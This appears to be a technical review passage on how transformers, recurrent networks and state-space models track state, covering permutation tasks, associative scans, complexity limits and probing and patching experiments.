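A running total is one of the simplest kinds of state, and a model that reads "12 + 30 + 7 =" could compute 42 by the time it reaches the 7. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B needs to do this. They replaced the activations at each token with an average over prompts that have the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The vector at "30" then still encodes 30 and its place as the middle number of a sum, but contains no information about the 12.

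This replacement did little harm in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers. Mamidanna and colleagues then let only the last token read the others, and only in the next two layers. After that, the last token received nothing more from the other tokens. This restricted model reproduced 99.5% of the full model's correct answers on sums of three numbers. It can't have computed 42 at the "30", because no token before the last ever received information about another number.

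The result shows that partial sums at earlier tokens are unnecessary, although the unrestricted model might compute them anyway. Two further tests suggest that the unrestricted model works much like the restricted one. Preventing the last token from attending to the numbers in layer 15 alone (counting from zero) lowered accuracy on every arithmetic task. In both versions, the correct answer first became readable at the last token around layer 24. The pattern is less clear in two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, whose restricted versions reproduced only 44% to 79% of the original models' correct answers. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that next-token training causes the pattern, because it rewards each position for its own prediction.

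The restricted Llama also handled sums written out in words, such as "The sum of 12 and 30 is". But when the numbers belonged to people or variables, it reproduced at most 2% of the full model's correct answers, both on short problems about John's and Jane's cookies and on Python programs of the form "a = 12; b = 30; print(a + b)". Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such texts need additional components. One likely candidate is the index found in the box experiments. To use the value of "a", a model has to link the name to the number, and the restrictions prevent any token before the last from recording that link.

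## Combining many updates in few layers

A model can wait until the last token to compute a sum because the order of the terms does not matter. Order does matter when the updates rearrange objects. For example, swapping the first two of three cups and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order. Researchers use such tasks to study state tracking without the complications of language. The model reads a list of reorderings, or permutations, and has to give the arrangement after each one. S3, the set of all permutations of three objects, has six members, and S5, the equivalent set for five objects, has 120.

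Transformers with about a dozen layers can learn to follow close to a hundred reorderings in a row, so they can't be applying only one per layer.

### One layer per update

Let L(t) be the lowest layer that holds the state s_t at position t. If a transformer computes every state from the one before it, L(t) is at least L(t-1) + 1, because attention reads only from lower layers. Applying this to every update shows that L(t) is at least L(0) + t, so a hundred updates take about a hundred layers.

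Running the same layers several times, as "looped" transformers do, raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Mozer and colleagues point out that each state must still sit higher in the stack than the last. They also describe a problem that appears long before the layers run out, citing Lepori and colleagues' finding that Gemma2-9B resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank" only in its deeper layers. The lower layers at later words can't access the resolved meaning, which leads to errors further on.

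The derivation assumes that each layer applies one update. A layer could apply ten at once if it had a separate response for every possible run of ten, but with six possible reorderings for each update, there are 6^10 such runs, or about 60 million. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) set aside such solutions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* because the width they need grows exponentially with the number of updates per layer. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that a class of two-layer networks similarly needs a width exponential in k to combine k reorderings.

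### Merging neighbouring updates

A network can avoid the limit by combining updates with each other before it applies them to any state. "Swap the first two, then swap the last two" amounts to a single reordering, "move the first object to the end", whatever the objects are. The grouping doesn't matter either, since (ab)c = a(bc), a property called associativity. So a network can merge the moves in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, with each layer doubling the number of moves that a vector covers. This is the associative scan. Li and colleagues, in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write it as

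h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^(l-1), l-1} · h_{t,l-1}

In layer l, position t fetches the product stored 2^(l-1) positions back and puts it in front of its own. If there is no position that far back, the product at t already covers every move up to t and stays unchanged.

For example, each reordering of the row ABC can be written as three digits that give the objects' old positions in their new order. 213 swaps the first two objects, 132 swaps the last two, and 231 moves the first object to the end. The table below follows eight moves. Digits show the product of only some of the moves so far, and letters show a finished arrangement.

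| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 213 | 132 | 231 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 312 | 213 |
| Before layer 1 | BAC | 132 | 231 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 312 | 213 |
| After layer 1 | BAC | BCA | 321 | 321 | 132 | 213 | 213 | 132 |
| After layer 2 | BAC | BCA | CAB | ACB | 312 | 231 | 312 | 231 |
| After layer 3 | BAC | BCA | CAB | ACB | CBA | CAB | BCA | CBA |

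The number of finished positions doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. At position 8, layer 1 combines moves 7 and 8 into 132. Layer 2 fetches the product of moves 5 and 6 from position 6, puts it in front of 132, and gets 231. Layer 3 fetches ACB, the arrangement after four moves, from position 4 and applies 231 to it to get CBA. At this rate, seven layers are enough for 128 moves.

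The digits in the table represent maps from old arrangements to new ones. After layer 2, position 8 holds "move the first object to the end", which correctly summarizes moves 5 to 8 for any starting row. If the moves are random, this map carries no information about the current arrangement, because the first four moves could have produced any of the six rows. A probe trained to read the arrangement at this point would be right one time in six, the same as guessing, although the network is one step from the answer. The combined effect of the last four moves could be read by a probe trained for that instead.

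Together, the three box operations in the opening example move everything that was in any box into Box A, leaving Box B with the stamp and Box C empty. A model could work this out without using the opening sentence. Until it applied the result to that sentence, a probe for the coin's location would find nothing.

A scan partly carries state forward and partly rebuilds it. Position 8 starts from the arrangement stored at position 4 but never uses the one at position 7. An experimenter could reveal this by patching, replacing the vector at position 4 after layer 2 with one for a different arrangement. A scan would then give a new answer only at position 8, because positions 5, 6 and 7 start from the arrangements at positions 1, 2 and 3. A network that carried its state forward would give a new answer at position 5 and every later position.

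Merging updates also requires a wider network, because a general map has to specify a new state for every possible old one. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, which works for any system with a finite number of states, the size of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the MLPs grows with the square of that number. This is manageable for 120 arrangements but infeasible for Othello boards, unless the network finds a compact way to store the combined effect of a run of moves.

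### Counting instead of merging

For three objects, one method uses the same number of layers however many moves there are. Every reordering of three objects consists of zero, one or two rotations (each moving the first object to the end), sometimes followed by a swap of the first two. The eight moves in the table contain 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0 rotations, and all except the third, fifth and seventh include a swap.

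A swap reverses the direction of the rotations after it, so a rotation counts as negative if an odd number of swaps came before it. The total is 0 − 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 2 + 2 + 0 = −2, which is equivalent to one rotation because three rotations restore the row. The five swaps have the same effect here as one because five is odd. One rotation followed by one swap turns ABC into BCA and then into CBA, the arrangement in the table.

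This needs only two counts, one of swaps and one of signed rotations. Attention can compute a count in one layer by averaging over all earlier positions, and an MLP can then reduce that count to a remainder.

Reorderings that break down into a series of counts like this form a solvable group. S3 and S4 are solvable, but S5 is not. A network can still count swaps in S5 to determine whether the permutation is even or odd, but this leaves 60 possible arrangements, and no further count narrows them down. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can track any solvable system with a number of layers that does not depend on input length.

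Complexity theory explains why S5 probably has no such solution. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. In NC1, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only two inputs. Every problem in TC0, including tracking S3, is also in NC1. Barrington showed in 1986 that S5 is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so a fixed-depth solution for S5 would give one for every problem in NC1.

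Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If such a transformer could track S5 at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ. Barrington's result also makes S5 a popular test case, because many other problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can take the form of a permutation task.

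Some tasks that look sequential have very shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues consider an agent on a line of cells who moves left or right unless a wall is in the way. A network can work out the agent's cell by finding the last time the agent stood at a wall and subtracting the left moves since then from the right moves. Subtracting over the whole sequence can give the wrong cell, because blocked moves have no effect. Two layers are enough for a line of any length, and Liu and colleagues found attention heads in trained networks that pick out these times at a wall.

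### What training finds

Training may not find a solution even when one has been proven to exist. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 different systems, using random sequences of length 100. For every system, including S5, at least one network predicted more than 99% of states correctly on new sequences. These figures are the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable. Networks needed more layers for the more complex groups.

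The solutions also generalized poorly. Transformers that tracked whether the number of ones in a sequence was even or odd did worse when the share of ones moved away from the half they had seen in training, and their accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfect in both tests. The transformers' errors would make sense if they first count the ones and then convert the total to "even" or "odd", because they would have had little practice with unusual totals. Updating the state step by step would require tracking only a single bit, but the transformers seem to use a count.

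Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, object that the scan by Liu and colleagues does not fit a standard transformer. It needs different weights for each input length and unusual position encodings, and it leaves out the residual stream. Their construction avoids these problems by repeating one block of eight layers about log2(n) times for n inputs. If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough (the brackets mean "round up"). An idealised scan needs only ⌈log2 n⌉ layers, and *T^2MLR* (2026) calls this scan the shallowest learnable solution known for S5. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses some of its extra layers to find the right positions and clear old values from the residual stream.

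They calculate that a 32-layer transformer can handle sequences of up to 107 inputs, and an 80-layer one up to 440,000. Those figures ignore the rounding in the formula, which lowers the limits to 64 and about 262,000. The 80-layer limit is still more than enough for most purposes.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects, which is as hard as S5. For each depth d, they recorded the largest number of reorderings n at which the best network was at least 95% accurate, and fitted d = 4.8 log2(n) − 15.8. By this fit, 6 layers can handle about 23 reorderings, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 310. Extra width helped far less, and doubling it in six-layer networks added about seven reorderings.

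Depth that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length therefore seems achievable in practice, though each doubling of the length requires almost five more layers instead of one. The fit is based on networks with 6 to 24 layers trained on sequences of up to 1,024 reorderings, and is not enough to determine which algorithm they learned.

### How to tell the algorithms apart

Li and colleagues compare four algorithms that a transformer could use. The sequential one applies one reordering per layer. The constant-depth one, which they call "parallel", uses counts and is possible for S3 but probably not for S5. The associative algorithm is the scan. The parity-associative algorithm counts swaps to find whether the arrangement is even or odd (its parity), then uses something like a scan for the rest.

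They trained probes for the arrangement and for its parity, and also used a form of patching. They took two sequences that differ only in their first reordering and ran the model on one, replacing every vector up to some position, at one layer, with vectors from the other. They then checked whether the final answer changed to match the other sequence's answer. This shows how far information about the first reordering has travelled by each layer.

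In the eight-move example, a scan uses the first move at position 1 before layer 1, at position 2 after layer 1, at position 4 after layer 2 and at position 8 after layer 3. The part of the sequence the experimenter has to replace therefore doubles in length with each layer. The table below gives the expected results for sequences of length T.

| Algorithm | Arrangements readable after layer l | Parity | Positions to replace |
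|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | about l/T | improves with the arrangement, or is not readable | one more per layer |
| Constant-depth | all, from a fixed layer | readable by a fixed layer | only the first at early layers, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | about 2^l/T | improves with the arrangement, or is not readable | twice as many per layer |
| Parity-associative | about 2^l/T | readable from an early layer | depends on whether parity changes |

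For the parity-associative algorithm, the patching result depends on whether the two sequences' final arrangements have the same parity. If they do, the doubling pattern appears. If they don't, replacing part of the sequence after the model has computed parity can't fully change the answer, because the last position already has the other parity. When the results are averaged over both kinds of pair, patching in a middle region restores the correct answer by about 50%.

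### What Li and colleagues found

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 reorderings for S3 and another million for S5, and used 90% of each set for training. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it to output the arrangement at every position. They also used Pythia models of other sizes and GPT-2 models, with and without earlier training on text.

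Every model examined in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. None matched the sequential or constant-depth pattern, even though the constant-depth algorithm would have worked on S3. Two copies of the same model could learn different algorithms just because they saw the training data in a different order.

The attention patterns are consistent with the results from probes and patches. Li and colleagues looked for heads in the early layers that attend more to odd permutations than to even ones, as a head that counts swaps would. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it clearly did so. The best heads in parity-associative models scored 90% on S3 and 84% on S5, while no head in an associative model scored above 6%. In associative models, attention formed a rough tree, with later layers attending across wider stretches of the sequence.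 When Li and colleagues deleted the vector at one position at a time, the positions that mattered were further apart in later layers.

The algorithms also lead to different errors. Both types of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the length they were trained on, and then accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues put the cutoff at 98% accuracy. In associative models, accuracy on the arrangement and on its parity fell to the cutoff at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate for longer, so at some lengths the model got the parity right but the arrangement wrong. Associative models generally did better on longer sequences.

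This difference appears early in training. Parity-associative models first learn the parity for all 100 positions and only then start to get the arrangements right, while associative models improve at both together, working up from short sequences to long ones. Architecture and pretraining affected which algorithm a model learned much more than size did. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not.

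Li and colleagues could also steer the choice with a preliminary task:

- Models trained from scratch always became associative if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents. These consisted of S3 reorderings whose frequencies depended on the document's "topic".
- Learning to predict parity first made models parity-associative, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative algorithm.
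- Predicting random reorderings made no difference.
- Starting with short sequences didn't help either. Two of five GPT-2 models became associative and three parity-associative, about the same split as without it.

The topic result is odd because those documents contain no arrangements to track. It suggests that the choice depends much more on which simple features a network finds first than on which algorithm suits the task.

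Li and colleagues warn that a model that uses a scan should produce these patterns, but so might a model that does something else. They probed only for the arrangement and its parity, so the evidence that the middle layers hold maps is indirect. A probe for the product of the last two, four or eight reorderings would test this more directly. How parity-associative models combine the remaining information is also unclear. Li and colleagues suspect that the process relies partly on memorisation, and different training runs store that information differently.

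Pythia-160M has 12 layers, fewer than the roughly 16 that Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives for sequences of length 100. The studies differ in width, earlier training and accuracy thresholds, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A network could also use fewer layers by merging three or more neighbours at once, and the doubling pattern is too rough to rule that out.

### Tracking only part of the state

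In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that small transformers often stop after the counting stage. They trained networks from scratch, most with four layers, on sequences of length 100 from many groups. Beyond the first few positions, the networks usually identified a class of possible states and spread their predictions almost evenly over its members.

On S4, the class was the parity, which leaves 12 of the 24 arrangements possible. After five million training steps, one network got the parity right 99.67% of the time from position 17 onwards. When it did, it chose the correct arrangement 8.28% of the time, or about one in twelve. A4 consists of the 12 even permutations of four objects, and networks can narrow the answer to four of them by counting. One network identified the right group of four 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98%. On A5, where counting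 gives no information, accuracy fell to chance.

Shuffling the earlier reorderings barely changed the predictions at these later positions. This is expected, because Zhang and Li prove that a model that ignores order can identify these classes but nothing more precise. Even on S3, where two counts would have given the full answer, their networks found the parity but picked the right arrangement only a third of the time.

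The five-million-step network tracked the exact arrangement only up to position 9, even by the lenient standard of 75% accuracy. With four layers, a scan could handle 16 positions and a sequential algorithm only about five. The results look like the first phase of training in the parity-associative models, but the second phase never got far. The parity-associative models may have got further because they were larger and many were pretrained on text.

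If a layer profile shows a probe getting a third of the arrangements right, the network might track the whole state a third of the time, or it might always track only the parity. Separate probes for the parity and the full arrangement would distinguish these cases.

### Permutations and programs

In most of these experiments, the training data gave the correct state after every update, but ordinary text rarely does. When Liu and colleagues hid a growing share of the states in their S5 data, transformers had trouble learning the task, while LSTMs did not. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turned the permutation task into Python sessions that shuffle variables and similarly found that transformers needed the code to reveal the state frequently. A language model may therefore never learn a scan from text, even if it has enough layers for one.

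Many tasks don't need the hardest kind of update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels of difficulty, with examples from programming. At the first level, the program sets a constant once. At the second, later lines can overwrite a variable, as in "x = 4" followed by "x = 2", and only the last assignment matters. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as in "x = x + 5", which a network can handle by counting. Only the fourth level, which includes swapping two variables, can be as hard as S5.

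The seven-box task is close to the second level, which fits the absence of layer-by-layer updating in the models that Tang and colleagues studied.

The benchmark tests sequences of up to 64,000 updates. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy fell steeply with length on the third and fourth, to almost zero on the hardest problems. Transformers trained directly on the fourth level failed to learn it even at the lengths they were trained on. Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn S5 at length 100 but reported only the best of many runs, which may explain part of the difference.

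## State carried forward in recurrent and state-space networks

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, transformers that had learned parity failed on longer sequences, while LSTMs remained perfectly accurate. An LSTM is a recurrent network that keeps a single fixed-size vector, the hidden state, and updates it after every token. It can therefore apply the same update across inputs of any length without adding layers.

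### One vector for the whole past

A recurrent network follows two rules, where y_t is its prediction after token t:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

y_t = g(h_t)

The update rule for the hidden state h_t has the same form as the world-state update s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t). But h_t holds whatever the network has learned to store, which may not be the world state.

Earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through the recurrent state h_t. A recurrent network reads "Put the stamp in Box B" before it reads the question, so h_t has to contain enough to answer for any of the three boxes. A probe should therefore find the contents of every box after every sentence, and at the same layer each time. When a transformer applies one update per layer, by contrast, the probe finds the contents at a deeper layer after each additional update.

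A successful probe wouldn't prove that the network updates its representation of the boxes as it reads. With only three operations, the vector might have room for a compressed list of them, and g could work out the answer from that list at the end. A recurrent network can therefore compute state on demand too, but this gets harder as the text gets longer, because a growing list has to fit in a vector of fixed size.

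A transformer has no such pressure, because its cache grows with the text. Mozer and colleagues illustrate the difference with the latch problem from the 1990s, in which a network reads one bit of information and needs it again much later. A recurrent network has to preserve the bit through every update until then, and this difficulty was a major motivation for the LSTM. The problem is trivial for a transformer because it can look the bit up.

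A model cannot look up an answer that the text does not contain. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers. Even without choosing a number, the model could have stayed consistent by working out the remaining range from its earlier answers, but it did not.

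### A running count

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland tested what recurrent networks and transformers store when they count. Each sequence has 1 to 20 object tokens followed by a trigger token. The network then has to produce one response token per object token, followed by an end token. No token stands for a number, and the training data left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. The recurrent networks were LSTMs and GRUs, and the transformers had two layers. Nearly all the analysis used networks that were more than 99% accurate.

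The simplest method is to count up during the objects and down during the responses, and stop at zero. To test whether a network does this, Grant and colleagues trained a rotation of the activation vector that gathers the supposed count into a few dimensions. They then copied the values in those dimensions from one sequence into another. Suppose the first sequence has shown three objects, and the second has shown one object and produced one response, so the network is about to stop. If those dimensions hold the count, the network should produce three more responses in the second sequence after the copy.

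The table shows the percentage of trials in which every later token matched the prediction, for a version of the task with three kinds of object token. It covers the single count, a program that keeps separate counts of objects and responses, and a program that gives each token a value of +1 or −1 and adds up all the values again at every step.

| | Single count | Separate count of objects | Value of one token |
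|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 94.6 | 48.1 | – |
| LSTM | 99.3 | 54.2 | – |
| Transformer without position encodings | 11.1 | – | 88.2 |
| Transformer with rotary position encodings | 12.7 | – | 80.0 |

This is strong evidence that the recurrent networks carry one count and use it, and much better evidence than a correlation would be. In a small LSTM, two neurons rose and fell closely with the count, but copying both across produced the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time. Copying failed more often for larger numbers and for larger differences between the two counts, so the networks seem to store something closer to a position on a line than to an integer in a computer program.

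The results were less clear when the objects and responses used the same token. The GRUs' score for a single count fell to 37.0%, although the LSTMs' stayed at 95.8%. Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map, which raised the GRUs' score to 99.1%. But the flexible map also scored about 97% to 98% for the program with two separate counts, so it can't be used to tell which program a GRU has learned.

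The two-layer transformers recompute the total at every step. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector after the first layer at the latest token with one from a different sequence. In 96.4% of trials, this did not change the later outputs.

Their low scores for the single count don't mean that the count is absent. The network has to stop when the number of responses equals the number of objects, so its prediction at that position must depend on the total or something equivalent. A network that recounts at every position would still fail the test, because the test requires later tokens to follow the copied value.

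A simpler one-layer transformer showed how recounting can work. Its attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. Objects shift this average one way and responses shift it the other. Grant and colleagues could change where the network stopped, with 100% accuracy, by adding extra copies of a token's contribution to the average.

They also claim that transformers must recompute in this way on any task for which they have too few layers. Their proof relies on the argument that each update takes a new layer. That rules out updating one step at a time, but not other methods that build on stored results, such as the associative scan that the networks trained by Li, Guo and Andreas seem to use. The claim that transformers avoid a cumulative state is therefore well supported for two-layer networks that count, but not for transformers in general.

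### Linear updates and the sign problem

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs are slow to train on long texts because each hidden state has to wait for the previous one. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, avoid most of the wait by making the update linear:

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

The matrix A_t determines what happens to the old state, and B_t determines what the new token adds. In S4, A_t is the same for every token. In Mamba, A_t depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each component of h by its own number without mixing them.

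Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the same layer without any reference to the previous state:

h_t = Σ_j (A_t A_{t-1} ... A_{j+1}) B_j x_j

Each earlier token contributes its own term to the state h_t, transformed by all the updates since. Software can therefore compute every h_t in parallel with an associative scan during training, then update the state one step at a time when generating text. Both methods give the same values, apart from rounding. Whether such a network carries its state or rebuilds it therefore depends partly on how the software runs it. In either case, everything a layer passes on from earlier tokens has to fit in one fixed-size vector.

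Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows what the numbers in A_t have to be able to do. Starting from h_0 = 1, a single number is enough:

h_t = (1 − 2x_t) h_{t-1}

A zero multiplies the state by 1, leaving it unchanged, and a one multiplies it by −1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state starts at 1 and becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1. It ends negative because the input has an odd number of ones. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with an added input term, in which a one changes the state h to 1 − h, so the state alternates between 0 and 1.

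Mamba computes the entries of A_t as exponentials that are always between 0 and 1, so multiplying by them can't flip the sign of the state. If A_t is 0.5 and each 1 in the input adds 1 to the state, a run of ones takes the state from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. After enough ones, rounding makes successive states identical, although the number of ones still alternates between odd and even.

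With A_t = 1, the state would count the ones. This works for short inputs, but the count needs more digits as it grows. The network also has to learn to turn any count into "odd" or "even", the step that probably caused trouble for the transformers on longer sequences.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and a finite number of layers cannot solve parity at every length if every matrix A_t has only real eigenvalues of zero or more. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. Sarrof and colleagues had earlier proved the result for diagonal matrices.

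Their remedy is to widen the allowed range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. They trained diagonal networks on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The networks did no better than guessing with the original range and got a perfect score with the wider one. The change does not seem to harm ordinary language modelling. Modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably and performed about as well as the originals.

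### Limits of diagonal matrices

Allowing negative entries in a diagonal transition matrix lets a network track parity, but it doesn't help much when the order of updates matters. A diagonal matrix multiplies each component of the state separately, so the product of several diagonal matrices is the same in any order. That product alone can't represent a sequence of swaps, because the result of the swaps depends on their order.

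Merrill and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in TC0, the class that also bounds transformers. The added terms or further layers could still make a network's state depend on input order, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither S4 nor Mamba can handle the hardest cases, such as tracking permutations of five objects over sequences of every length.

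Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three groups with 60 elements each, so the number of possible states was always the same. The first was addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. The second was A4 × Z5, where order matters but counting can still solve the problem in principle. The third and hardest was A5, the even permutations of five objects. The training data gave the correct state after every input, and the researchers recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy at each sequence length.

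An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer for each group, however long the sequence. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as A5 sequences got longer, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers for longer A4 × Z5 sequences, although the theory allows a fixed number. Either these designs can't express the shallow solution or training doesn't find it.

Some everyday tasks are as hard as tracking permutations of five objects. One example is working out who ends up with which coin when five people each hold a coin and the text says which pairs trade. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chess board is equally hard when the notation gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. In their construction, twelve moves swap Black's pieces on a8 and c8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Real games contain nothing like this, so the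 proof concerns the worst case. Kim and Schuster's box prompts are easier because their wording does not encode such permutations.

A state-space model can use its hidden state to keep a value or a running sum that later predictions need, so calling the state an "illusion" is a little strong. However, S4 and Mamba cannot apply some updates to it indefinitely. They did slightly better than transformers on the two harder groups, where transformers needed at least as many layers and often more. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show what a probe would find in the hidden state, or whether Mamba stores a game board or the contents of boxes there.

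Merrill and colleagues tested a version of S4 whose A_t is a full matrix that depends on the token. One layer of it learned all three groups, as the ordinary recurrent network did. A full matrix can mix the components of the state, so it can easily express a swap. But producing and multiplying a large matrix at every token takes a lot of computation.

### Swaps built from reflections

DeltaNet is a linear recurrent design that mixes components at a lower cost. It stores pairs of keys and values in a matrix H, and updates it with

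H_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) H_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T

where I is the identity matrix, k_t is a key of length 1 and v_t is a value. With β_t = 1, the update erases whatever H holds under the key k_t and writes v_t there instead. If the key stood for Box B and the value for the stamp, the new contents would replace the old ones. A transformer can't do this with its cache, where old entries stay as they were.

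With β_t = 2, the matrix in front of H_{t-1} is a reflection, and one of its eigenvalues is −1. Reflections include swaps. If k_t points along the difference between two components, the update exchanges them:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| before | coin | empty |
| after a reflection with k = (1, −1)/√2 | empty | coin |

"Move everything in Box B to Box C" swaps the contents of the two boxes when Box C is empty. But the usual DeltaNet limits β_t to between 0 and 1, which lets it erase but not swap. Grazzi and colleagues double β_t, so that one layer can in theory follow any sequence of swaps, however long.

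Some reorderings take more than one swap. For example, moving the first of three objects to the end takes two. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies several updates of this kind for each token, each with its own key. With n updates per token, a single layer can handle reorderings that affect up to n + 1 objects, so four updates are enough for any permutation of five objects.

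Siems and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 128 permutations. With two updates per token, one layer learned the permutations of three objects. With one update per token, the network needed three layers, although they prove that two layers would be enough. More updates per token also helped networks on sequences longer than those in training, but running time grows in proportion to the number of updates.

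These networks are the clearest example of models that carry state forward and also train quickly. With enough updates per token and enough layers, they can in principle track any system with a finite number of states. An Othello board would still be difficult to track, because which discs flip depends on the discs already on the board, while within one layer the transition matrix A_t depends on the latest token but not on the state it updates.

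### States that end up too deep

A transformer that keeps updating a state can run out of layers. Mozer and colleagues also emphasise that early layers at later tokens can't read what the model computed in a deep layer, which can cause errors after only two steps.

Their example is a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, the model gave advice for a river bank. When asked whether this bank was likely to have an ATM, it answered that this was highly likely. The second answer switched to the financial meaning of "bank" with no mention of the contradiction.

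The proposed explanation is that the model resolves "bank" late, as Lepori and colleagues (2025) found in Gemma2-9B. Using Patchscopes, a method for inspecting hidden vectors, they found a mixture of both meanings in the lower layers. In the diagram by Mozer and colleagues, the correct meaning appears in the sixth layer. At the word "ATM", the first five layers read only the ambiguous versions of "bank", and could start to build an answer around the more common association between banks and cash.

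The conversation is weak evidence for this account. The model's first reply explicitly mentions a river bank, which puts the right meaning back into the text, where even the lowest layers can use it. A lack of access therefore can't fully explain the second answer. Higher layers at "ATM" could also have used the resolved meaning to correct the early interpretation. The measurements in Gemma are more relevant, because Lepori and colleagues linked the delay to errors that occur when the model forms its answer before resolving the meaning. Mozer and colleagues also note that Gemini sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this mistake much less often.

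They cite Biran and colleagues' *Hopping Too Late* (2024) for similar trouble with two-step questions. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, a model must find the country before looking up the capital. If it finds the country only in a deep layer, any lower layers that could have supplied the capital have already run.

The number of operations in a text overstates the problem because, as Mozer and colleagues point out, a transformer can store different parts of the state in different vectors and update each part separately. In the box example, the coin moves twice and the stamp goes into Box B in between. The text has three operations, but the coin's location depends on only two updates, since putting the stamp away does not affect the coin. The transformer runs out of layers only when a single chain of dependent updates gets too long.

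### Recurrence in depth and across steps

Researchers have tried to get around the limit by adding recurrence to transformers. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, have what Mozer and colleagues call recurrence in depth. Recurrence across steps instead passes a result from one token to the same layer or a lower one at the next token. The difference determines how many updates a network can apply one at a time:

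| Design | What a layer can read at earlier tokens | Updates it can apply one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with L layers | results from lower layers | about L |
| Looped transformer with K passes | results from lower layers and earlier passes | about K × L |
| Recurrence across steps | results from the same layer or higher ones | no fixed limit |

Looping raises the limit without removing it, because all tokens go through each pass together. Twelve layers run four times have the same limit as a network with 48 layers. The limit disappears only if the number of passes grows with the input, and then each further update makes the computation longer.

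In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained networks to track five coloured balls as pairs of people swapped them, then give the final arrangement. The looped networks ran one pass per swap. Training used sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and scored only the final answer. The table shows how often the networks placed all five balls correctly on longer sequences.

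| | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, looped | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven separate layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Four wider layers, looped | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve wider layers, separate | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Looping clearly helped, even though the single looped layer did about as much computation in training as the network with seven separate layers. But on 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped networks were close to guessing. The learned update itself must have failed on longer sequences, since four layers looped 40 times amount to 160 layers, which is enough depth. Extra passes during testing helped somewhat, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that the network refines its answer over many passes rather than applying exactly one swap per pass.

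The results also depended heavily on the form of the input. The networks in the table received each swap as a single token and had no position encodings. The one-layer looped network failed even on 2 to 10 swaps when it read them as ordinary sentences of several tokens. With standard position encodings, it reached 100% on 2 to 10 swaps but only 0.3% on 11 to 19. A looped language model that reads normal text would face this harder, multi-token input.

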